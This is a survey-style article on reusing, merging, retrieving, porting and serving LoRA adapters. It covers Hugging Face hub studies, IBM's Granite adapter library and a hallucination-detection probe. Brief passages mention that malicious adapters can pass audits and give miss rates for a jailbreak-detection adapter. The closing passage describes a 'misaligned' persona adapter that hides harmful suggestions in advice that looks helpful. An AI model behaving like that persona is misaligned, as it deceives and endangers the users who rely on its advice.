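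*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the tags on 1,922,385 models. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models were trained from scratch and have no base to name, but nearly all must have had training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) tried to turn hub pages into machine-readable lists of what went into each model. On average, the model cards covered 19.5% of the documentation such a list needs. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. The figure is high partly because one faulty field is enough for a model to count.

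*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling some of these gaps automatically, using models' configuration files and any tags they have. For now, anyone who wants to reuse an adapter often has to run it to find out what it does.

### Merging adapters from the hub

Liu's team chose adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, because it had more adapters on Hugging Face than any other model at the time. They left out adapters that lacked licence information, were in older file formats or used unusual LoRA features. They also removed files with matrices of the wrong shape or invalid numbers. This left 958 adapters from roughly 290 contributors, at least half of whom supplied only one. Most had ranks between 8 and 64. About 80% changed all the main attention and MLP matrices, while 91 changed only the attention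 query and value matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done with GPT-3.

The team tested them on 62 tasks, including science exam questions, maths word problems, spotting complaints in tweets and judging in six languages whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they used 100 labelled examples, 80 for training and 20 for choosing the best version.

They first attached one adapter at a time and used the examples to adjust how strongly it acted on each matrix. They did this for every adapter on every task, more than 59,000 combinations in all. The best adapters raised accuracy by more than 5% of the base model's score on several tasks, so some uploads contain something useful. But few did noticeably better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples, and on some tasks no hub adapter helped much.

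Merging several adapters might work better, since each could contribute part of what a task needs. In ordinary task arithmetic, one coefficient usually scales the whole sum. Adaptive merging gives each adapter its own coefficient and uses examples of the new task to set them:

W = W₀ + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … + cₖBₖAₖ

Here W₀ is a matrix of the base model, k is the number of adapters, and the scaling constants are left out as before. The adapters stay fixed and only the coefficients c₁ to cₖ change. A helpful adapter should end up with a large coefficient and a useless one with a coefficient near zero.

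A well-known version is LoraHub, which Huang and colleagues proposed for reusing adapters on tasks with only a few examples. It picks adapters at random and gives each a single coefficient for the whole model, starting at zero. A search tries different sets of coefficients and keeps the set with the lowest loss on the examples. The search runs the model without calculating gradients (how the loss would respond to a small change in each coefficient), which saves memory. LoraHub adds the A matrices and the B matrices separately, so its merges also contain unwanted cross terms.

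Another method, AdaMerging, does use gradients. In Liu's tests, it had a separate coefficient for each adapter on each matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices that adapters usually change, so merging 30 adapters this way requires 6,720 coefficients, compared with 30 for LoraHub. Liu and colleagues also searched for the best combination of such design choices and based their own method on the result. Their method ranks all 958 adapters by their accuracy on the examples, takes the top 30, and tunes a coefficient for each adapter on each matrix.

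With a prompt and no adapter, Llama averaged 46.7% across the 62 tasks. A new adapter trained on the 100 examples averaged 65.7%. The table shows the results of merging hub adapters, with and without the new adapter.

| Method | Hub adapters only | Hub adapters and the new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all 958 | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Plain average of 30 chosen at random | 49.6% | 53.6% |
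| TIES, 30 chosen at random | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging, 30 adapters | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, 30 adapters | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Averaging all the hub adapters gained less than three points over prompting. Including the new adapter barely changed that average, presumably because it had only about a thousandth of the total weight. TIES gained nothing, and its results depended heavily on its settings and on which adapters it merged. Liu and colleagues suspect that TIES doesn't suit LoRA because it was designed for full fine-tuning.

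Tuning the coefficients helped far more. The best merges of hub adapters alone gained 18.5 points over prompting, slightly less than the 19 points gained by training a new adapter. Anyone who can tune coefficients already has labelled examples, and could use them to train an adapter instead. Earlier papers on adaptive merging often didn't compare it with training a new adapter.

The highest score, 67.5%, came from merging hub adapters with the new one. That was 1.8 points higher than the new adapter scored alone, so the hub adapters still seemed to add a little.

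### Random numbers did almost as well

To find out what the selected hub adapters contributed, Liu's team replaced all their weights with random numbers drawn from a distribution with the same spread. They left the new adapter unchanged and tuned the coefficients again. Average accuracy was 67.2%, so about 1.5 of the 1.8 points didn't depend on what the hub adapters had learned in training.

The choice of hub adapters also mattered little when the new adapter was included. Picking the 30 with the best accuracy on the examples clearly beat picking 30 at random only when the new adapter was left out. This may be because the new adapter received a much larger share of the total tuned coefficients than any other adapter.

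Liu and colleagues think the random matrices help by acting as regularisation, a general name for anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. This is a real danger with 80 examples. They tested the idea by training the new adapter with standard forms of regularisation, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, and weight decay, which pulls its weights towards zero. They also tried smaller batches. The best of these runs reached 65.9%, barely above the ordinary new adapter's 65.7%, and several did worse.

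If merging with random adapters is a form of regularisation, the usual techniques don't reproduce its effect. Liu's team suggest that the thousands of extra coefficients may help, or that the merge behaves a little like an average of several models. Part of the gain might also have a simpler cause, because the procedure readjusts the new adapter's strength on every matrix, which could improve the adapter even if no others were merged with it. The cause of the gain is still uncertain, but there is quite direct evidence that the contents of the hub adapters contributed little.

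This is hard to reconcile with the good results in earlier papers. Those papers usually merged adapters that researchers had trained themselves on a chosen set of tasks, so Liu and colleagues tried merging each of the new adapters they had trained for the 62 tasks with the most useful adapters from the other 61. These "in-house" merges did consistently better than merges with hub adapters. When the team left out the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most useful in-house adapters for each task, the advantage shrank as they removed more, until the merges did about as well as those with random numbers.

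Adapters can therefore help each other, but apparently only when their tasks are closely related. When an experimenter trains a few dozen adapters on similar benchmarks, most of them will have closely related tasks. The nearly one thousand adapters taken from Hugging Face included too few that were closely related to these 62 tasks.

The main findings also held for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model with 1,956 usable adapters on the hub. Prompting alone averaged 57.8%, a new adapter 66.8%, and the best merge that included the new adapter 68.1%. When the merge included the new adapter, random adapters again did about as well as carefully chosen ones. LoraHub without the new adapter scored 54.2%, worse than using no adapter.

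A third method, π-Tuning, which trains the selected adapters as well as their coefficients, did well on Llama but fell to about 25% on Qwen3. It normally uses the adapters' training data to find related tasks. Since that data wasn't available, Liu's team compared the squares of the adapters' weights instead, which on Qwen3 favoured adapters that made very large changes to the model.

Recycling looks more promising when there is less data, which is when people would most want to do it, but the results are also least clear there. With 10 examples per task instead of 100, the new adapter averaged 54.6% and a merge of hub adapters alone averaged 57.8%. Real hub adapters also beat random ones in this setting. However, the published table also lists 57.8% for prompting, which scored 46.7% on Llama in the main experiment. Merging gained nothing over prompting the unmodified model if 57.8% is correct,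 but gained 11 points if the figure should be 46.7%.

### Two checks before merging

An adapter may also fail to help because it was never suitable for the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes checking for this before merging, using two tests that don't require running the model.

The first compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model the user has. The names must match exactly, so an adapter for Llama 3 8B fails if the user has Llama 3.1 8B. The second measures the size of the whole weight update:

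size = √(sum over all adapted matrices of ‖(α/r)BA‖²)

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. An adapter passes if its size is above 1.0. The team measured the product BA because the sizes of B and A separately can be misleading. Doubling B and halving A changes both matrices but leaves the update, BA, the same.

To see how often adapters pass, they searched Hugging Face for LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They shuffled the results and took 40 for each model.

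| | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loaded correctly | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Named another base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Had a near-zero update | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Only 6 of the 80 adapters (7.5%) passed, and all 6 were for Llama. Two-thirds of the adapters that loaded were for a different base model. Results were similar for three other models, with 3 to 5 of the 40 sampled adapters passing for each.

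The study measured how often a person who searches by model name, and looks no further, would pick an adapter that doesn't fit. This is useful to know, since many people presumably choose adapters this way. The result doesn't mean that more than 90% of public adapters are broken. Aharon and colleagues say that many of the rejected ones may work perfectly well on their own base models. Most of the Mistral adapters, for instance, were for version 0.1 or 0.2, and someone with one of those versions could use them. The sample also depends on how Hugging Face ranks its search results.

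The checks may also be too strict. If names must match exactly, an adapter would be rejected for being trained on an identical copy of the model that another account had uploaded under a different name. The size cut-off of 1.0 is debatable too. One adapter passed with a size of just 1.07 and still lowered accuracy on school maths problems by more than 5 points when used alone, so an adapter slightly below the cut-off could easily have a real effect. At least four of the Llama adapters failed without appearing in either of the table's failure categories. Their sizes may have been below the cut-off but not close to zero.

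### What a bad adapter does to a merge

Aharon's team then measured how much these failures affect a merge. They had picked six candidate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct by hand, and two failed the checks. One was described as a coding adapter and took up 160 megabytes, but its update had a size of only 0.02, and the model gave practically the same answers with and without it. The other was presented on its hub page as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Its update had a size of 46, nearly three times the largest update among the adapters that passed.

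The four that passed were for mathematics, coding, general language tasks and medicine. To see how much of the base model's existing ability would remain, the team merged them in several ways and tested the results on GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

| Merge of the four adapters that passed | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
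| Added at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Added with a coefficient of 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

Adding the updates at full strength lowered maths scores by about 10 points and programming scores by about 18. Halving the updates recovered nearly all of the maths loss and about two-thirds of the programming loss. Ilharco and colleagues also found that sums of task vectors work best with coefficients of about this size. On Mistral, where the team merged the two hand-picked adapters that passed, the GSM8K score fell from 49.8% to 44.7% at full strength but only to 49.2% at half strength.

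The base model was preserved, but it had few skills to gain from these four adapters. Used alone, the mathematics adapter raised accuracy on a set of harder maths problems by one point, which is less than the standard error of 1.6 points. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.0%. The coding adapter scored three points below the base model on HumanEval, also within the margin of error. The general adapter's gain of 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness was borderline. So an adapter can pass both checks and still not be much good at the task in its title. The team acknowledges that a malicious adapter can also pass.

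The team searched for the best coefficient for each adapter on a sample of GSM8K training problems. The best coefficient for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, meaning the merged model did better at school maths when they subtracted that adapter. With that setting, accuracy on the full GSM8K test was 67.2%, higher than with full-strength addition but lower than with halving every adapter.

They then tested the effect of the rejected adapters. They first repeated the full-strength merge of the four good adapters with newer testing software and got 61.5% on GSM8K, close to the earlier 60.3%. When they replaced the coding and medical adapters with the two rejected ones, accuracy fell 12.4 points to 49.1%. Someone comparing merging methods on such a set could easily blame the method for damage that came from one bad file.

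The Llama 3 adapter caused nearly all of the swing in accuracy. Adding it to the four good adapters lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-zero adapter changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. The damage was hard to spot in casual use. On ten short prompts, the model with the Llama 3 adapter behaved much like a model with an ordinary adapter.

Aharon and colleagues attribute this damage to the wrong base model, but their experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the adapter's size. They added an unusually large update at full strength, and they didn't test the same adapter on Llama 3, where it might have harmed maths as well. Other evidence suggests that a mismatch between closely related models often does less harm. The adapters that Chen and colleagues moved to a later release of the same model lost less accuracy, and those that Xu and colleagues tested after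 further pretraining of the base model still did better than no adapter. A mismatched base model is a good reason to be suspicious of an adapter, but this one case doesn't show how much harm other mismatches would do.

### How far the second study weakens the first

Aharon's team criticise how Liu's team filtered the adapters. They point out that removing files with wrong shapes or invalid numbers can't catch an adapter made for Llama 3, because Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture. If many of the 958 adapters were made for the wrong model, their poor results would be less surprising, and it would be unfair to conclude that public adapters contain little useful knowledge.

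The criticism is correct, but the 43% mismatch rate among the Llama adapters that loaded probably doesn't apply to Liu's collection. Aharon's team took whatever a text search returned, while Liu's team collected adapters whose stated base was Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct or a compressed version of it, which should exclude most of those that openly name another model. Some stated bases will still be wrong, as on the hub page for the Llama 3 adapter, but nobody has measured how many.

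Near-zero updates are a more serious possibility, because Liu's team didn't check for them. If they were as common as in the other sample, about 270 of the 958 adapters did almost nothing. Those adapters would weaken the plain averages and take up places in any random selection. They should matter much less to the best method, which first measured every adapter's performance on the task and kept only the top 30. Tuning could then reduce the coefficient of any adapter selected by luck. Even if 400 adapters were useless, the method would still have had more than 500 to choose from.

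The four adapters that passed the audit also give little reason to expect that a cleaner collection would have changed the outcome. They had the right base and a large enough update but brought no clear improvement on their own subjects. An audit can remove harmful or ineffective adapters, but it can't supply one that is relevant to the task. Liu's in-house experiment suggests that the adapters lacked this relevance.

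The first study's advice to train a new adapter before trying to merge old ones still looks sound for someone with 100 labelled examples, but the second study makes it less certain why the hub adapters failed. Liu and colleagues had already said that their selection method might have missed the useful adapters, or that hub adapters might not combine well with a new one because people trained them so differently. They said that poor documentation made it hard to tell which explanation was right. Undetected defects are now a third possible explanation. Rerunning the merges after checking all 958 adapters would show how much these defects matter, and the checks require few resources.

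### Finding the relevant adapter

If only closely related adapters help, a good way of finding them could make a large collection more valuable. Liu's team chose one set of adapters per task. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) instead selects adapters for each question, without training a separate model to select them.

Their method uses the fact that an adapter pushes the model in a characteristic direction when the model processes the kind of text the adapter was trained on. For each adapter, they take 20 training examples and average the vectors that reach a given matrix of the base model. Multiplying that average, μ, by the adapter's update, BA, gives a reference vector p = BAμ. When a question arrives, they average its vectors in the same way to get h, and calculate r = BAh. The adapter's score is the cosine of the angle between r and p. A score near 1 means the adapter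 would push the model in nearly the same direction as it did on its own training data. They then combine the three adapters with the highest scores, giving more weight to higher scores. They do this separately for each matrix, so different layers can use different adapters.

D Souza and colleagues tested this with 48 adapters for Llama 2, each trained on one language task. In the harder version, they withheld the adapter for the task being tested, so the method could use only the other 47. Scores are averages of several quality measures, on a scale from 0 to 100.

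| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own adapter | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| LoRAWeaver, own adapter available | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| LoRAWeaver, own adapter hidden | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| Best other method, own adapter hidden | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the task's own adapter was hidden, D Souza and colleagues' method beat every other selection method they tried, including one that uses a trained search model. Comparing directions was important, because the 7B model's score with the hidden adapter fell from 47.7 to 39.5 when they compared the base model's vectors without first passing them through the adapters. Even with the right adapter available, their method scored 6 to 8 points below using that adapter directly, so retrieval is the worse choice for someone who already knows which adapter fits.

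These adapters also resemble Liu's in-house collection more than those on the hub. A single research team trained all 48, at the same rank and on a well-known set of tasks. The method needs sample training data for each adapter, but only 7.1% of models on the hub name a dataset. Scoring each adapter takes about 0.006 seconds per question, or 0.3 seconds for all 48, but would take nearly 6 seconds for 958 adapters and 20 minutes for 200,000. A large hub would need a quicker way to reduce the number of candidates first. Nobody has tried LoRAWeaver on strangers' uploads, so it isn't known whether retrieval would make the adapters that Liu's team tested useful.

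### Moving a skill to a new base model

Mismatches between adapters and base models will keep accumulating as long as developers release new models and old adapters stay on the hub. One response is to make skills portable between models. *PorTAL*, from Ramp Labs, the research group of the financial software company Ramp, does this by storing each task in a form that isn't tied to a particular model.

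It represents a task as a list of 256 numbers. A separate neural network reads the list and produces the A and B matrices for each layer of a language model. Most of that network is shared between language models, and only a thin final part converts its output to a particular model's dimensions. Ramp Labs trained the task lists and the shared part on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. To move the tasks to a new model, they froze the lists and the shared part and trained only the thin part on examples from each task.

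They evaluated the result on 14 multiple-choice tasks by asking how much of a new adapter's benefit it recovered:

recovered gain = (accuracy of the moved skill − accuracy of the base model) / (accuracy of a new adapter − accuracy of the base model)

On Qwen3-8B, the base model scored 66.7%, new adapters 79.5% and PorTAL 79.2%, so PorTAL recovered about 98% of the new adapters' gain. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is from a different model family and splits text into tokens differently, it recovered about 94%. On Qwen3-8B, PorTAL needed about 500 examples per task to match the accuracy of new adapters trained on about 1,000. It did worse on some tasks, recovering 42% of the gain on a set of elementary science questions and 57 to 61% on two tests of common sense.

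Ramp Labs also tried translating finished adapters directly with their own version of *Cross-LoRA*. This scored 68.5% on Qwen3-8B, or about 14% of the gain. Papers on translation often divide the translated adapter's accuracy by that of a new adapter, which gives a more flattering figure. By that measure this result is 86%, but the base model with no adapter would get 84%.

PorTAL could save work for a company that maintains the same set of skills across many models and keeps its training data. It can't convert an adapter from the hub, because it has to learn the task from examples and needs more of them for every new model. Existing uploads would need either the kind of direct translation that did poorly here or an owner who still has the data and is willing to retrain the adapter.

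## IBM's library of single-purpose adapters

IBM maintains a small, curated collection of adapters for Granite, its family of open language models. It trains each adapter for one defined job on one base model and, unlike many uploaders to open hubs, explains how the adapter was trained and tested. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had five adapters for the chat model Granite 3.2 8B Instruct.

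Each of the five adapters helps with one part of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question, and the model answers from those passages. The search may miss the right passages, the documents may not contain the answer, or the model may still make something up.

### Adapters that work like functions

IBM calls the adapters "intrinsics", after the functions built into some programming languages. A programmer can use such a function without knowing how the computer carries it out. An intrinsic likewise has a fixed input and output format, so IBM can replace the adapter or the base model behind it without changes to the application.

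| Job | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Conversation ending with a question | The question, reworded to make sense on its own |
| Answerability | Conversation ending with a question, plus documents | "Answerable" or "unanswerable" |
| Uncertainty | Conversation ending with a question or an answer | One of ten certainty levels, from 5% to 95% |
| Hallucination detection | Conversation ending with an answer, plus documents | A faithfulness score for each sentence of the answer |
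| Citation | Conversation ending with an answer, plus documents | The document sentences that support each sentence of the answer |
| Jailbreak detection | A user's prompt | Y or N |

IBM described the last adapter in a separate paper. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its safety training should prevent.

The fixed outputs let ordinary software act on the result. For instance, if the answerability adapter returns "unanswerable", a program can reply "I don't know" without asking the model for an answer. The query rewriting adapter improves search. In IBM's example, a conversation about the chief executive of Apple continues with "and for Microsoft?", which is nearly useless as a search query, so the adapter rewrites it as "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" On 260 test questions that depended on earlier conversation, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages in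 the top 20 search results from 44% to 66%, the same as when people rewrote the questions.

### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

Suppose a document says that a museum opened in 1994 and closes on Mondays. A user asks about the museum, and the model answers, "The museum opened in 1994. Children get in free." IBM's software splits the answer into sentences and numbers them 0 and 1. It then gives the adapter the conversation, the document and a fixed instruction to score every sentence.

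The adapter returns a range between 0 and 1 for each sentence number. A high score means the documents support the sentence, so sentence 0 should score close to 1 and sentence 1 close to 0. The software checks the output's format and matches the scores to the original text, so an application can highlight or remove the claim about children. The adapter can also mark a sentence as too short to judge, or as telling the user that the question has no answer.

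A sentence can get a low score and still be true. Children may well get in free, but the document doesn't mention it. The adapter checks the answer against the documents it receives, so it can't catch a mistake that the answer copies from them.

Danilevsky's team tested the adapter on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers with labelled hallucinations. They flagged an answer as hallucinated if any of its sentences scored below 0.1. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

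| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's adapter | 72.2% | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 68.2% | 61.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 45.6% | 33.2% | 90.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 43.7% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 30.8% | 18.8% | 84.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo caught more hallucinations than the adapter, but two-thirds of its warnings were false, compared with about a third of the adapter's. The adapter missed nearly a quarter of the hallucinated answers. It is accurate enough to pick out answers for a second look, but not to certify an answer as correct.

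Danilevsky and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the 2024 paper that introduced RAGTruth, so the results don't show how the adapter compares with current models. They didn't report how well Granite detects hallucinations without the adapter, so some of the lead over Llama-2-13B may come from a better base model.

### Using several adapters in turn

When the search results didn't contain the answer, the unmodified Granite model declined to answer only 8% of the time. The answerability adapter raised this to 37%, but the share of answerable questions that the system tried to answer fell from 97% to 88%.

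The uncertainty adapter is designed to be calibrated, so about 75% of the answers it rates at 75% certainty should be correct. On exam questions from subjects it was not trained on, the average gap between stated certainty and actual accuracy was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 20 for the base model. It works only for answers from its own base model, because another model may answer different questions correctly.

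An application can call several of these adapters one after another. Their weight updates are never added together, so they avoid the interference seen in merged adapters, but the results of one step can still affect the next. Danilevsky's team measured this with a score that gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question and partial credit for answering an answerable one, depending on how faithful the answer is to the documents. Granite alone scored 50 out of 100. Adding either query rewriting or the answerability check raised the score to 57, and adding both raised it to 61.

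The combined gain was 11 points, less than the 14-point sum of the separate gains. The team also warn that adapters can give results that are hard to reconcile. For example, an answer might get a high certainty score but a low faithfulness score, and the application's developer has to decide what to do with it.

### Running many adapters on one server

A server can do all these jobs with one copy of Granite, as long as it leaves the adapters unmerged. Suppose three requests arrive together, one for the hallucination adapter, one for the answerability adapter and one for ordinary chat. At a weight matrix W, their input vectors are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The server computes Wx₁, Wx₂ and Wx₃ in a single operation, then adds B₁A₁x₁ to the first result and B₂A₂x₂ to the second, leaving the chat result unchanged.

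A rank-32 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds only about 1.6% to the arithmetic. The difficulty is mostly organisational, because graphics processors work best when they do the same large calculation for many requests, but each request may need a different pair of small matrices. The software has to find the right pair for each request and decide which adapters to keep in fast memory.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems for serving multiple adapters. Among those that stated the number of adapters in their main test, the median was 20. Ten systems reported some test with at least 1,000. The reported speed-ups are hard to compare because many papers used vLLM, a popular program for running language models, as their baseline, but the name referred to at least five different set-ups. A library with a dozen adapters is well within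 the range that researchers have tested. Less evidence exists on serving thousands of adapters to real users, and Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that shows which adapter each one used.

### Switching adapters in the middle of a conversation

Sharing W saves memory, but switching adapters during a long conversation still takes a lot of computation. An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the results determine how much of each earlier value to use. The keys and values of old tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache.

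An ordinary LoRA adapter makes this cache unusable. If it changes the key matrix from W_K to W_K + BA, every stored key is wrong for the adapted model. Changing other matrices causes the same problem in later layers, because their inputs change. The server therefore has to run the whole conversation through the model again, even if the adapter only produces a single score.

Activated LoRA, which Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activated LoRA*, avoids this by leaving earlier tokens alone. A short marker in the text turns the adapter on. For the token at position t, with input vector xₜ, the key is:

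- W_K xₜ if the token comes before the marker
- (W_K + BA)xₜ if it belongs to the marker or comes after it

Queries and values follow the same rule. A token in these models can draw only on tokens before it, so nothing after the marker affects the tokens that precede it. The keys and values before the marker are therefore identical to the base model's, and the server can reuse them.

With 10,000 tokens in the cache and 20 new ones, an ordinary adapter has to process all 10,020 before producing any output, while an activated adapter has to process only the 20 new ones. Several activated adapters can check the same answer using one shared cache. An adapter can also check a user's prompt first, and the base model can then use the same cache, reprocessing only the text from the marker onwards, which is usually short.

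Greenewald and colleagues timed this on seven models with up to 14 billion weights. The base model generated 256 tokens, and an adapter then generated a 16-token evaluation. The evaluation was 2 to 7 times faster than with ordinary LoRA for 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts.

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes building the method into vLLM and testing it on models with up to 123 billion weights. With 65,000-token prompts, the adapter's evaluation was up to 58 times faster, and its first token arrived more than 100 times sooner. A whole request speeds up less because the base model still has to write its answer. The advantage also shrinks when long conversations fill the cache and the server has to overwrite parts of it.

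An activated adapter has a harder task than an ordinary one. An ordinary adapter can change how the model represents the whole conversation, so that the relevant information is easy to pick out later. An activated adapter has to work with the base model's representation, and sometimes needs a higher rank. On IBM's own tasks, this made little difference to accuracy:

| Test | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
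|---|---|---|
| Answerability of single questions (F1) | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Answerability in conversations (F1) | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| Relevant passages found after query rewriting (top 20) | 76% | 74% |
| Jailbreaks detected | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The activated adapter missed 13.7% of jailbreaks, about a third more than the 10.2% missed by the ordinary one. Both were trained on prompts meant to persuade a model to misbehave, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of attack.

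Greenewald's team also compared the methods on seven other tasks with four base models. The median difference in accuracy was zero, but results varied widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activated adapter scored 35.2% against 86.1% on a Hindi task, and 88.9% against 52.0% on a question-writing task. The team attributes much of this variation to small datasets. The activated adapter showed no consistent loss of accuracy, but the results are too noisy to rule out a moderate loss on a particular task.

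An ordinary adapter can also reuse the base model's cache, although the keys and values will be slightly wrong. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B. With 8,000-token contexts, the time to the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, excluding the time to build the cache. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, although an adapter trained with a different random seed lost only 0.8 points. On questions about long documents, the quality score fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points out of 100. This could be a reasonable compromise for someone who has ordinary adapters and can't retrain them.

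### The library in late 2026

IBM now has three libraries for its Granite 4.1 models, according to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*. One contains the RAG adapters. The Core Library checks general properties, such as a response's certainty and whether it meets requirements. The Guardian Library checks safety, factual accuracy and compliance with a company's policies. Its main safety adapter covers jailbreaks, according to IBM's *granite switch 4.1 8b preview*. The adapter flags risks for the surrounding software, unlike the safety adapters that change which requests a model refuses.

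The requirement checker shows how much an adapter can improve a small model. When prompted to check requirements, Granite 4.1 3B had a balanced accuracy of 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the adapter, it reached 84%.

IBM has also made the adapters easier to install. Its experimental Granite Switch toolkit packages a base model and its adapters as a single model, with an added layer that turns on the right adapter when a special token appears. IBM uploaded versions in three sizes in May 2026, each with 12 adapters according to the AI bench's *Granite-Switch 4.1* (2026). In a public demo, *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, one adapter checks each draft against the user's requirements, and two more rate the final answer for certainty and safety. All of them reuse the stored conversation.

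In these examples, ordinary software decides when to call an adapter. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) let a Qwen model decide instead. The model sometimes did better than a hand-written rule, but the test used only two adapters and artificial tasks.

IBM still has to keep the library up to date with new base models. It released Granite 4.2 in August 2026, and IBM Research's announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, doesn't mention the adapter libraries. Because the interface is fixed, applications could move to a new model with few code changes, but IBM would have to test each adapter on that model and probably retrain it.

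### When a detector changes the model

IBM's hallucination adapter runs after the base model finishes its answer, so it can't affect the wording. A detector that runs while the model is writing could catch errors sooner, but it may also change what the model writes.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors of this kind. They had Llama models write long factual answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the names, dates and citations as supported or not. These labels concern facts about the world, whereas IBM's adapter compares an answer with supplied documents. The team used the labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations:

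p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a token's vector in one of the model's last layers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability p that the token is part of a hallucination. This probe only reads the model's activations, so it doesn't change the answers. In a second version, the team also trained a LoRA adapter in the layers before the probe to make hallucinations easier to detect.

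The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated detail gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.90. With false alarms on 10% of correct details, the detector with the adapter caught 72% of the hallucinated ones.

To check the adapter for side effects, the team tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original model's.

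| Detector | AUC | MMLU | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 0.854 | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Probe and adapter | 0.894 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| Probe and adapter, with a penalty for changing the model | 0.890 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty applies whenever the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. Without it, the adapter made the model clearly worse at its ordinary work, because training rewarded only detection and the adapter could alter activations that the model also needs for writing. The penalty removed almost all of the damage and reduced detection accuracy very little, so Obeso and colleagues recommend it.

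The team also noticed that some models with weakly penalised adapters became more cautious, although it had trained the adapters to detect errors, not to express doubt. When asked about a referee, the original Llama 3.3 70B confidently gave the wrong name. The adapted model also gave a wrong name, but added that it couldn't confirm it. It also said that it couldn't solve an anagram for which the original had made up an answer.

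This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the drop in quality. It consists of a few examples, and the team saw the effect only when the probe read the model's final layer. More caution might be welcome, but it would complicate using such a detector to measure how often the original model hallucinates, because the detector would be checking answers from a model it had already changed.

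## Steering a model with behaviour adapters

IBM's adapters each do one job, while behaviour adapters change a model's manner or values in every conversation. A behaviour adapter is a task vector, so in principle multiplying it by a single number can strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Behaviour adapters are therefore an alternative to steering vectors, which change a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. The two methods are mathematically related, but one can't always replace the other.

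### A set of personalities on Hugging Face

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for 11 personas on three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Most of the personas describe a manner of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant or remorseful, but three are more about values. The "loving" persona is gentle and supportive, the "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful suggestions in advice that looks helpful.

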